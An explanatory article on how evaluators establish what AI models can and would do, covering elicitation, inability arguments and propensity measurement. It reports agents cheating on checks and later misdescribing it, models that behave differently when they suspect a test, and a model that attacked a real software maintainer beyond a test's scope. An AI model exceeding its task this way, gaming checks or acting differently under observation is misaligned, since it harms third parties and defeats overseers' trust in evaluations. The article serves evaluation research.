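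Sometimes the smaller claim is enough. Barnett and Thiergart separate the risk that people will misuse a model from the risk that the model will cause harm by acting on its own. Misuse depends only on what people could get the model to do. If evaluators are better at elicitation than anyone who might misuse the model, and they fail to get it to do something, misusers will probably fail too. Evaluators may have real advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training or permission to train it further on dangerous tasks, but they lose these if the developer publishes the weights or somebody steals them. In 2024 Barnett and Thiergart thought evaluators could probably outdo amateurs but perhaps not a hostile state, and that actual evaluations fell well short of what the argument required.

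They also conclude that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on what a model can do, because there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation has brought out all of the model's abilities. One reason they give is that models learn from material in the prompt. A model that narrowly fails each part of a dangerous task might learn what it is missing from a few pages of text.

This is right if "establish" means "prove". But Barnett and Thiergart add that a failure is not, on its own, strong evidence that the ability is absent. That seems too sweeping, because a model's failure at a task after training on thousands of good examples is much better evidence than one unsuccessful prompt. Their own argument about misuse depends on this difference, since they treat the failures of skilled evaluators as informative.

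### Extrapolating from easier tasks

We expect people who fail at easy tasks to fail at harder ones of the same kind. If someone struggles with fractions, we don't need to see them attempt differential geometry 1,000 times to conclude that they can't do it. Item response theory can put a number on this expectation. Suppose an evaluator has measured a model's ability as 2, using tasks of difficulty 0 to 4. For a task of difficulty 10, the theory's simplest formula, given earlier, yields a chance of success of about 0.03 per cent. To get such a low limit from the 3/n rule, she would need about 9,000 failures in a row at the harder task, while the formula requires no attempts at it.

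She gets it by assuming that the same curve continues beyond the tasks she tested, and that one number describes how hard a task is for this model. Her estimate of ability is also an estimate for one set-up. If the buffer overflows in the earlier example were all equally difficult, an improvement from 5 to 71 per cent would correspond to an increase in ability of about 3.8. The same increase would change her predictions like this:

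| | Difficulty 2 | Difficulty 6 | Difficulty 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability 2 (original set-up) | 50% | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| Ability 5.8 (better scaffolding) | 98% | 45% | 1.5% |

The chance of success at the hardest task is still small, but it is more than forty times what it was. Tools may also change the shape of the curve. A model that multiplies without tools gets worse as the numbers get longer, but with a calculator the length hardly matters, so an extrapolation from short numbers to long ones would be badly wrong. The method is most convincing when the evaluator has tested it by correctly predicting results on harder tasks with several set-ups.

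Developers also extrapolate from one model to the next. They look for a *precursor*, an easier ability that they expect to appear before a dangerous one. If the present model lacks the precursor, they assume that a slightly larger model will lack the dangerous ability. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways this can fail. The gap between the two abilities may be so small that both appear between one round of tests and the next, or a single improvement may produce both at once. A better method of elicitation could produce both without any change to the model.

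### What the mechanism rules out

We are confident that the burnt match was not soluble because of what we know about wood. Knowledge of how a system works can likewise rule out an ability, sometimes with certainty. Suppose software changes every capital letter to lowercase before text reaches a language model. Unless the rest of the text shows which one the user typed, the model cannot tell "Polish" from "polish", since both reach it as "polish". Neither rewording the question nor training the model further will help while the software stays in place.

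Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, turns this into a general theory. Mahran groups together the inputs that a system cannot tell apart. The system replies in the same way to every input in a group. (If it draws random numbers, Mahran counts the random seed as part of the input.) So if two inputs in a group have no correct answer in common, the system must get at least one of them wrong. But a system that can tell two inputs apart may still be unable to answer either correctly. For example, a program that only copies out its input distinguishes every input from every other, but can do nothing else with them.

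With the capital letters, we can read the software and see that it loses the distinction, but it is harder to find out which distinctions a trained model has lost. Researchers sometimes use a *probe*, a small program that reads the numbers inside a model as the model runs. If the probe gives different readings for two inputs, the model's internal states must differ, but if the readings are the same, the model may still distinguish the inputs, because the probe may have discarded the difference. For example, a probe that rounds to one decimal place reports both 0.31 and 0.28 as 0.3. Mahran concludes that a probe can show that a distinction is absent only if it preserves everything it reads.

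An evaluator who looks only at behaviour has a similar problem, which Mahran calls a one-sided bound. Imagine a shopkeeper who can tell red from green but not scarlet from crimson. She tests an assistant by holding up coloured cards and asking for matching ones.

- An assistant to whom red and green look alike must treat them alike, and will make a mistake if she holds up both.
- An assistant who sees the same colours as she does can pass.
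- An assistant who also distinguishes scarlet from crimson can pass too, by treating them as one colour.

So if an assistant passes every such test, the shopkeeper can tell that the assistant sees at least as many differences as she does, but not how many more. Mahran proves that if the shopkeeper tries every colour, no other test she can mark will reveal more about which colours the assistant can tell apart. Giving the assistant better lighting or more encouragement doesn't help her learn more, but getting help from a friend with better eyesight might. The theorem shows only that the assistant could hide the extra distinctions by behaving in some way, not how hard it would be to work out that behaviour. Mahran also assumes that the assistant's answer to one card never depends on earlier cards, which is often false of language models in a conversation.

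Ordinary evaluations have the same limit. A marker who can't follow proofs beyond a certain level may be able to confirm that a model reaches that level, but she can't rule out that it goes further.

### Theorems about what a design can compute

A mathematical proof can cover every method, including those nobody has thought of, as Claude's proof of Valiant's conjecture does. For a square table of numbers with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the *determinant* is ad − bc and the *permanent* is ad + bc. Larger tables work similarly but need many more terms, over six billion for a table of 13 rows and 13 columns. Mathematicians have long known shortcuts for the determinant. As NDTV explains, Claude proved that no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent. However you arrange the additions and multiplications, the number of steps does not stay below any fixed power of the table's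 size.

The theorem establishes a universal "it cannot" without anyone having to try all the arrangements, but only for calculations made up of additions and multiplications. It leaves open whether some other kind of calculation could find the permanent quickly.

Some theorems also concern the design of language models. Most of these models are *transformers*, which pass text through a fixed number of layers. In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that in a single pass, a transformer whose numbers have limited precision can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. A circuit can solve these problems with the same number of layers however long the input is, using a reasonable number of gates that each turn on when enough of their inputs are on. In the class NC¹, which contains TC⁰, the number of layers may grow slowly as the input gets longer.

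Following five cups on a table while somebody swaps them two at a time is a problem in NC¹. If the two classes are different, no transformer of this kind can do it in a single pass for every length of game, whatever its weights and whatever the prompt. That would be a very general "cannot", but it has three restrictions:

1. It depends on an assumption. Nobody had proved that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different as of August 2026.
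2. It concerns a single pass. A model that writes down where the cups are after each swap only ever has to deal with one swap at a time.
3. It concerns games of unlimited length, so a large model might follow fifty swaps, or five thousand, without contradicting it.

Progress on circuits has been fast since August, but it hasn't removed the assumption. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that an OpenAI paper of November 2026 contains a new lower bound for general circuits. The number of gates such a circuit needs to check whether a list contains a repeated item grows faster than the length of the list. Researchers had wanted such a bound since the early 1970s. It doesn't separate TC⁰ from NC¹, because a circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve the problem by comparing every pair of items at once. Researchers have been able to prove so little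 about what circuits cannot do that showing growth "faster than the length of the list" was a breakthrough.

Assumptions of this kind can turn out to be false. Around 2000 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the *exponential time hypothesis* about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of "true" or "false" for each of n variables satisfies a list of simple conditions. There are 2ⁿ choices, and the hypothesis was roughly that no algorithm can do fundamentally better than trying a large share of them. Most researchers believed it, largely because nobody had found an algorithm that did.

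Then in October 2026 an OpenAI model found one. Aaronson gives its running time as roughly exp(n/√log n). The exponent eventually becomes smaller than any fixed fraction of n, which refutes the hypothesis, though √log n is still less than 4 when n is a million. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, a computer has checked the proof in Lean for a slightly weaker time bound that still refutes the hypothesis. The algorithm does not settle whether P equals NP, because its running time grows faster than any power of n.

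About 25 years of failures had supported a "cannot", and one success overturned it. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), an interview with Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams, who had long doubted the hypothesis, mentions that hundreds of studies rely on it. Many of them prove that *if* the hypothesis is true, no algorithm can solve some other problem faster than a certain limit. These proofs are still valid, but because the hypothesis is false, they no longer give any reason to believe in the limits. Some of the limits may still be correct, but researchers will need other arguments for them.

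Even a theorem that needs no assumption may not apply to the systems people use. Futurism's *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds* describes a paper in which Vishal Sikka and his son Varin argue that language models cannot carry out tasks beyond a certain complexity. The headline is about agents, which are models with tools and other software around them, but Vishal Sikka told *Wired* that the limit applies to a "pure LLM" and that people can build components around a model that overcome it. If a model's design limits how much calculation it can do for each fragment of text, a longer reply adds more calculation and a tool that runs code may add a great deal more, so a limit on the weights isn't a limit on the agent.

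### Inability arguments in safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe to use. It may include an *inability argument*, which concludes that the system won't cause a certain harm because it can't. Suppose a developer worries that a model could help amateurs break into hospital computers (the example is invented):

1. An amateur could break in only with a model that finds new flaws in the hospital's software.
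2. The flaws in the test are no harder to find than the flaws in that software.
3. The model found no flaws in the test, in 1,000 attempts with each of twelve methods.
4. No amateur will find a better method while the model is in use.
5. Therefore the model will not enable an amateur to break in.

Only step 3 reports a test result. Step 1 is false if an amateur can get in by sending the staff a convincing email that asks for a password, because the model could write that email. Step 2 is false if the hospital's software is older and worse than the software in the test. Step 4 is false if somebody publishes better scaffolding next month. The argument also assumes that the model is not withholding the ability. Mahran stresses that any case for inability based on behaviour alone has to assume this.

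Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that regulators should require developers to state such assumptions openly and justify them. Their examples, which match the steps above, are that the developer has thought of all the important threats, that the test tasks are a fair substitute for the real ones, and that elicitation was good enough. They want development to stop if tests reveal an unacceptable danger or if the developer cannot adequately justify the assumptions. This rule is severe, since they think nobody can currently justify many of these assumptions well. But it puts the burden of proof on the people who claim that the model can't do something, which is reasonable because that claim is much harder to support than the claim that it can.

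*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes something similar, called a "Validity Case". The assessor asks what exactly the claim is, whether the measurements support it, and which assumptions rule out other explanations of the result. In the hospital example, other explanations of the 12,000 failures include poor prompts and unusually difficult flaws. The supplier has to give evidence of what the system can and can't do, and whoever deploys it has to show that this evidence applies to their setting; neither can do this just by filling in a checklist.

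How much evidence the assessor should demand depends on how bad an error would be, who it would harm, whether it could be reversed and what the alternatives are. A developer doesn't always need to know why a model failed before acting. If an inexpensive filter would block the dangerous requests, the developer can install it without knowing whether the model lacked the ability or just a good prompt. The developer does need to know which it was before deciding to leave the filter out or publish the weights.

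## What a system would do, as distinct from what it can do

A developer who can't show that a model lacks a dangerous ability may argue instead that the model wouldn't use it. This is a claim about the model's *propensity*, which in AI evaluation means how strongly a system tends to act in a certain way. (Popper's propensities were probabilities belonging to an experimental set-up.)

A model that would not do something may still be able to do it. For example, a model trained to refuse may be able to write the file-locking program that it declines to write. A model may also try to do something it can't. One that can't predict next week's lottery might still give six numbers to anyone who asks for a prediction. A model that would attack a hospital's computers but lacks the skill may become dangerous as soon as somebody gives it better tools.

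The two claims also need different evidence. A single success that luck can't explain, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, is enough to establish an ability. But a single case of a model deleting a user's files shows that it can delete them and is weak evidence of how often it will. One deletion in a million conversations is about what we would expect from a model with a very weak tendency to delete files.

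A single act may still be alarming. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that a model had attacked real people during one of its tests. AISI could not yet tell how far the model had taken the situation for fiction, but it called the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new", a description that one occurrence is enough to support.

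### Too little and too much

In item response theory, a model's chance of success keeps rising with its ability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) points out that with tendencies, one can often have too much as well as too little. Suppose someone offers you a choice between $10 for certain, a 50 per cent chance of $30 and a 1 per cent chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5, so the second is best if you only care about the average. Someone who is too cautious would take the $10, and someone who is too willing to take risks would try for the $500.

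With σ(x) for 1/(1 + e^−x), the two kinds of curve are:

- Capability: P = σ(a(θ − b))
- Propensity: P = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

P is the probability of success, and a is the steepness of the curve. In the capability formula, θ and b are ability and difficulty, as before. In the propensity formula, θ is the strength of the tendency, and l and u are the lower and upper limits of an "ideal band". The factor with l is small when the tendency is too weak, and the factor with u when it is too strong. The constant A makes success certain in the middle of the band. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also make the curve steeper for narrow bands, which keeps the probability at each limit close to one half.

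They put the band for the three gambles at −3 to 1, on a scale where higher numbers mean more aversion to risk. With their basic steepness set to 1, the formula gives the figures on the right. The middle column shows a capability curve with difficulty −3 and the same final steepness:

| θ | Success, if θ is an ability | Success, if θ is risk aversion |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 4% | 4% |
| −3 | 50% | 54% |
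| −1 | 96% | 100% |
| 1 | over 99% | 54% |
| 3 | over 99% | 4% |

As the upper limit u goes to infinity, the propensity curve becomes the capability curve, so an ability is the special case in which no amount is too much.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues measured four propensities in twelve language models: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, introversion, and "ultracrepidarianism", the habit of giving opinions on things one doesn't know about. For each propensity, they wrote about 250 easy multiple-choice questions, so that wrong answers would reflect a tendency rather than a lack of ability. Another model, GPT-4.1, assigned each question its band using a written scale. The researchers then calculated which θ best fitted each model's right and wrong answers.

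To test the method, the models were instructed to lean one way or the other, in seven grades from −3 to 3. The measured value, θ, usually followed the instruction closely, with a correlation of 0.9 or more, though one model's introversion hardly responded (0.12). With no instruction, Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 for risk aversion, which indicates a strong preference for risk. Since a short instruction can change θ so much, θ describes the weights together with the prompt.

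They also tested whether propensities help to predict success on other questions. They trained a simple program to predict which of 360 questions a model would answer correctly, half of which had no answer in the accompanying text. They scored the program by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for pure guessing. Given only the abilities each question required, it averaged about 0.68. Adding how far each question invited ultracrepidarianism, the tendency to answer beyond one's knowledge, raised this to about 0.69, and the gain for individual models was usually 0.02 or 0.03. On six existing benchmarks not built around a propensity, three of the propensities together added 0.019 when the program was tested on a benchmark it had not trained on. When it had already trained on questions from the same benchmarks, the gain was 0.0015,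 which could easily be chance.

These gains are small, but the clearer one on existing benchmarks came from unfamiliar tasks, where evaluators most need help. Exam questions with right answers are still quite different from the question of what an agent would do with access to somebody's server.

### How often models cheat

Most evaluators report a tendency as the percentage of cases in which a model does something. In December 2026 the startup Gray Swan published figures for how often AI agents cheat, meaning that they exploit a loophole to pass a check without doing the task. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that, across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 per cent of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated 4.1 per cent of the time. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between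 AI Models* lists much higher rates for Grok 4.7 (50.9 per cent) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8 per cent).

Differences as large as that between 0.8 and 62.8 per cent probably don't come from the choice of scenarios alone. The smaller differences are harder to interpret. If all 25 scenarios count equally, a model that always cheats in one of them and never in the other 24 has a rate of 4 per cent. Compare it with a model that cheats 5 per cent of the time in every scenario (the figures are invented):

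| | Scenario 1 | Each of the other 24 | All 25 weighted equally | Half the work like scenario 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | 0% | 4% | 50% |
| Model B | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Model A looks slightly more honest when the scenarios are weighted equally, but a company whose work often resembles scenario 1 should choose model B. The weights matter here just as they did for cups falling on stone and carpet. Reporting a separate rate for each scenario would let readers apply their own weights.

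A different set of scenarios can also give a different figure for the same model. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Opus 5.5 has a cheating rate of 11 per cent on CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. That is still the lowest rate on the list, and the next lowest is 39 per cent. Some of the gap between 4.1 and 11 per cent may come from what each organisation counts as cheating. In hacking tests it described in July 2026, AISI counted any action that broke the rules or went outside the task's scope. By that standard, five models cheated in 7.8 to 14.1 per cent of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, and AISI warned that its monitoring software might have missed some cases.

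Gray Swan recommends aiming for a cheating rate "very close to 0%", because agents get opportunities to cheat many times a day. At a rate of 0.8 per cent, an agent with 100 independent opportunities has a 55 per cent chance of cheating at least once. At 4.1 per cent, the chance is over 98 per cent.

### Replaying an attack

To find out what a model would do if the stakes were real, an evaluator usually has to fake them. If the model detects the fake, the evaluator learns what it does when it treats the stakes as fake, which is a different conditional. The incident that AISI reported in August was unusual because the stakes were real and the model treated them as fake.

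In July 2026 AISI gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 the challenge of hacking into a simulated network to retrieve a piece of data. Internet access was on, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. After the model failed to get in, it submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the challenge and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The attack failed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs.

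Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. Would it have stopped if it had known they were real? Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tried to find out for AISI by replaying the incident:

1. They went back to the point just before the model submitted the malicious code, and took the summary of earlier work that a model relies on when a task becomes too long.
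2. They made up to 16 edits to the summary, each suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, or that the internet was real.
3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with software imitating the internet so that nobody could come to harm.
4. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked it direct questions about the maintainer and the rules.

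After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet it continued the attack, or prepared to, in all 25 runs with 16 edits, which gives 95 per cent confidence that the true rate in that set-up was above 88 per cent. Facts about the victim had made no difference, but when the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued in only 3 of 25 runs.

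This is good evidence that, at that point in the task, Mythos 5 would have attacked even if its notes had described the maintainer as real. It is weaker evidence about what the model would have done if it had learned this at the start, before settling on the plan. The starting point matters a great deal. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that when Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from a particular point in the record, it began the attack in 83 per cent of runs, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. Järviniemi and colleagues also wrote 100 new simulated scenarios of the same general kind. The results for Mythos 5 were:

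| Situation | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original test, from the beginning | any action out of scope | 21% |
| Restart from a point chosen by Anthropic | starting the attack | 83% |
| Restart just before the malicious submission, 16 edits | continuing the attack | 100% |
| The same, with "DO NOT ATTACK" added | continuing the attack | 12% |
| 100 new scenarios | trying to deliver malicious code | 60% |

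Each rate describes one kind of act in one kind of situation, so none is a general rate at which Mythos 5 attacks people. Predicting its behaviour in a new situation requires deciding which row that situation most resembles. All five rows concern hacking challenges, so they provide little evidence about how the model would behave on a task such as sorting invoices.

Other models had lower rates in the new scenarios. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, and Opus 5 tried to in 1 per cent of runs. When Opus 5 held back, its written reasoning mostly mentioned harm or the rules, whereas GPT-5.5's mostly mentioned practical obstacles. If the reasoning is a fair guide to the causes, GPT-5.5 might well attack more often where attacking is easier, which the two percentages alone would not show.

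### Recognising the test

Opus 5.5 never attacked in either experiment. But it and other recent Anthropic models raised the possibility that the task was a test of their conduct much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in its reasoning in 2 per cent of the new scenarios. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the difference comes from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test. Mythos 5's high attack rate is easier to trust because the model seldom suspected a test and had already attacked a real person.

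In some tests, AI models now very often suspect that they are being evaluated. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes tests of unreleased models. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that in one of these tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 per cent of runs.

Suppose a model behaves perfectly in 100 runs of such a test but suspects an evaluation in 96 of them. If suspicion is enough to make it behave, only the other four runs are informative. With no attacks in those four, the attack rate when the model suspects nothing could still be as high as 53 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If the model behaved perfectly in 1,000 runs and suspected nothing in 40 of them, the limit would fall to about 7 per cent. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports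 that Anthropic thinks models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect, so even this limit may be too low.

A model may suspect a test and still behave as it would otherwise. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, distinguishes how often a model recognises tests from how much this changes its behaviour. In its own tests of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of the transcripts. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the effect's size, or even its direction.

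A model that suspects it is being tested could behave better or worse than it otherwise would. If it suspects a test of its honesty, it has a reason to behave well, but if it suspects a hacking game, it may treat a warning as an obstacle the designers want it to overcome. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models with high rates of "metagaming", roughly, reasoning about the test itself. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even though their rates were inaccurate.

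Evaluators also should not excuse an attack because the model labelled its target as simulated. Mythos 5 applied that label to a real person for poor reasons. It often cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files, and sometimes the year 2026, although that was the correct year. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, regardless of the model's statements about the simulation.

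### Asking the model

Asking a model what it would do would take much less work than testing its behaviour. The replays don't directly test whether its answers would be accurate, because the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether an attack would cause harm, whether it was in scope and whether the maintainer was real, but not whether it would attack. Judging an attack harmful isn't the same as predicting that one won't attack, just as a smoker who says that smoking is harmful hasn't predicted that they will stop. The mismatch between the model's answers and its actions does show that an evaluator can't assume a model will act on the judgements it gives when questioned. Five other models also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people.

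A model's forecast is evidence about its conduct only if the forecast varies with the conduct. Suppose that a model would attack in 20 situations out of 100, and that an evaluator asks about each one beforehand. The model says "I would not attack" in 76 of the 80 situations where this is true, and in 18 of the 20 where it is false. Of its 94 denials, 18 are wrong, or 19 per cent. The evaluator started with a probability of 20 per cent, so a denial has told her almost nothing. If the model had made only 2 false denials, the figure would have been under 3 per cent, and its word would be worth having. (For a model that attacks only some of the time in a given situation, the evaluator should ask for a probability.)

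To learn which kind of forecaster she has, the evaluator must compare the model's forecasts with its behaviour in situations she can test, then assume that it forecasts about as well in those she can't. There are reasons to doubt that the forecasts will be accurate. According to The Decoder, models that had cheated in AISI's July tests did not reliably admit it afterwards, and described their conduct as wrong in fewer than half of cases. A model that misdescribes what it has just done is unlikely to be much better at predicting what it will do. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also object to "what would you do" questions in general, because the answer has no consequences. The longer Mythos 5 worked on its task, the more often it said that the maintainer was simulated, so an accurate forecast at the start would have had to allow for the bad reasoning that came later.

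But a model's prediction that it would attack can be informative even if the model is poor at predicting its own behaviour. In the example with 18 false denials, the model predicts an attack six times and is right twice, so such a prediction raises the probability of an attack from 20 to 33 per cent.
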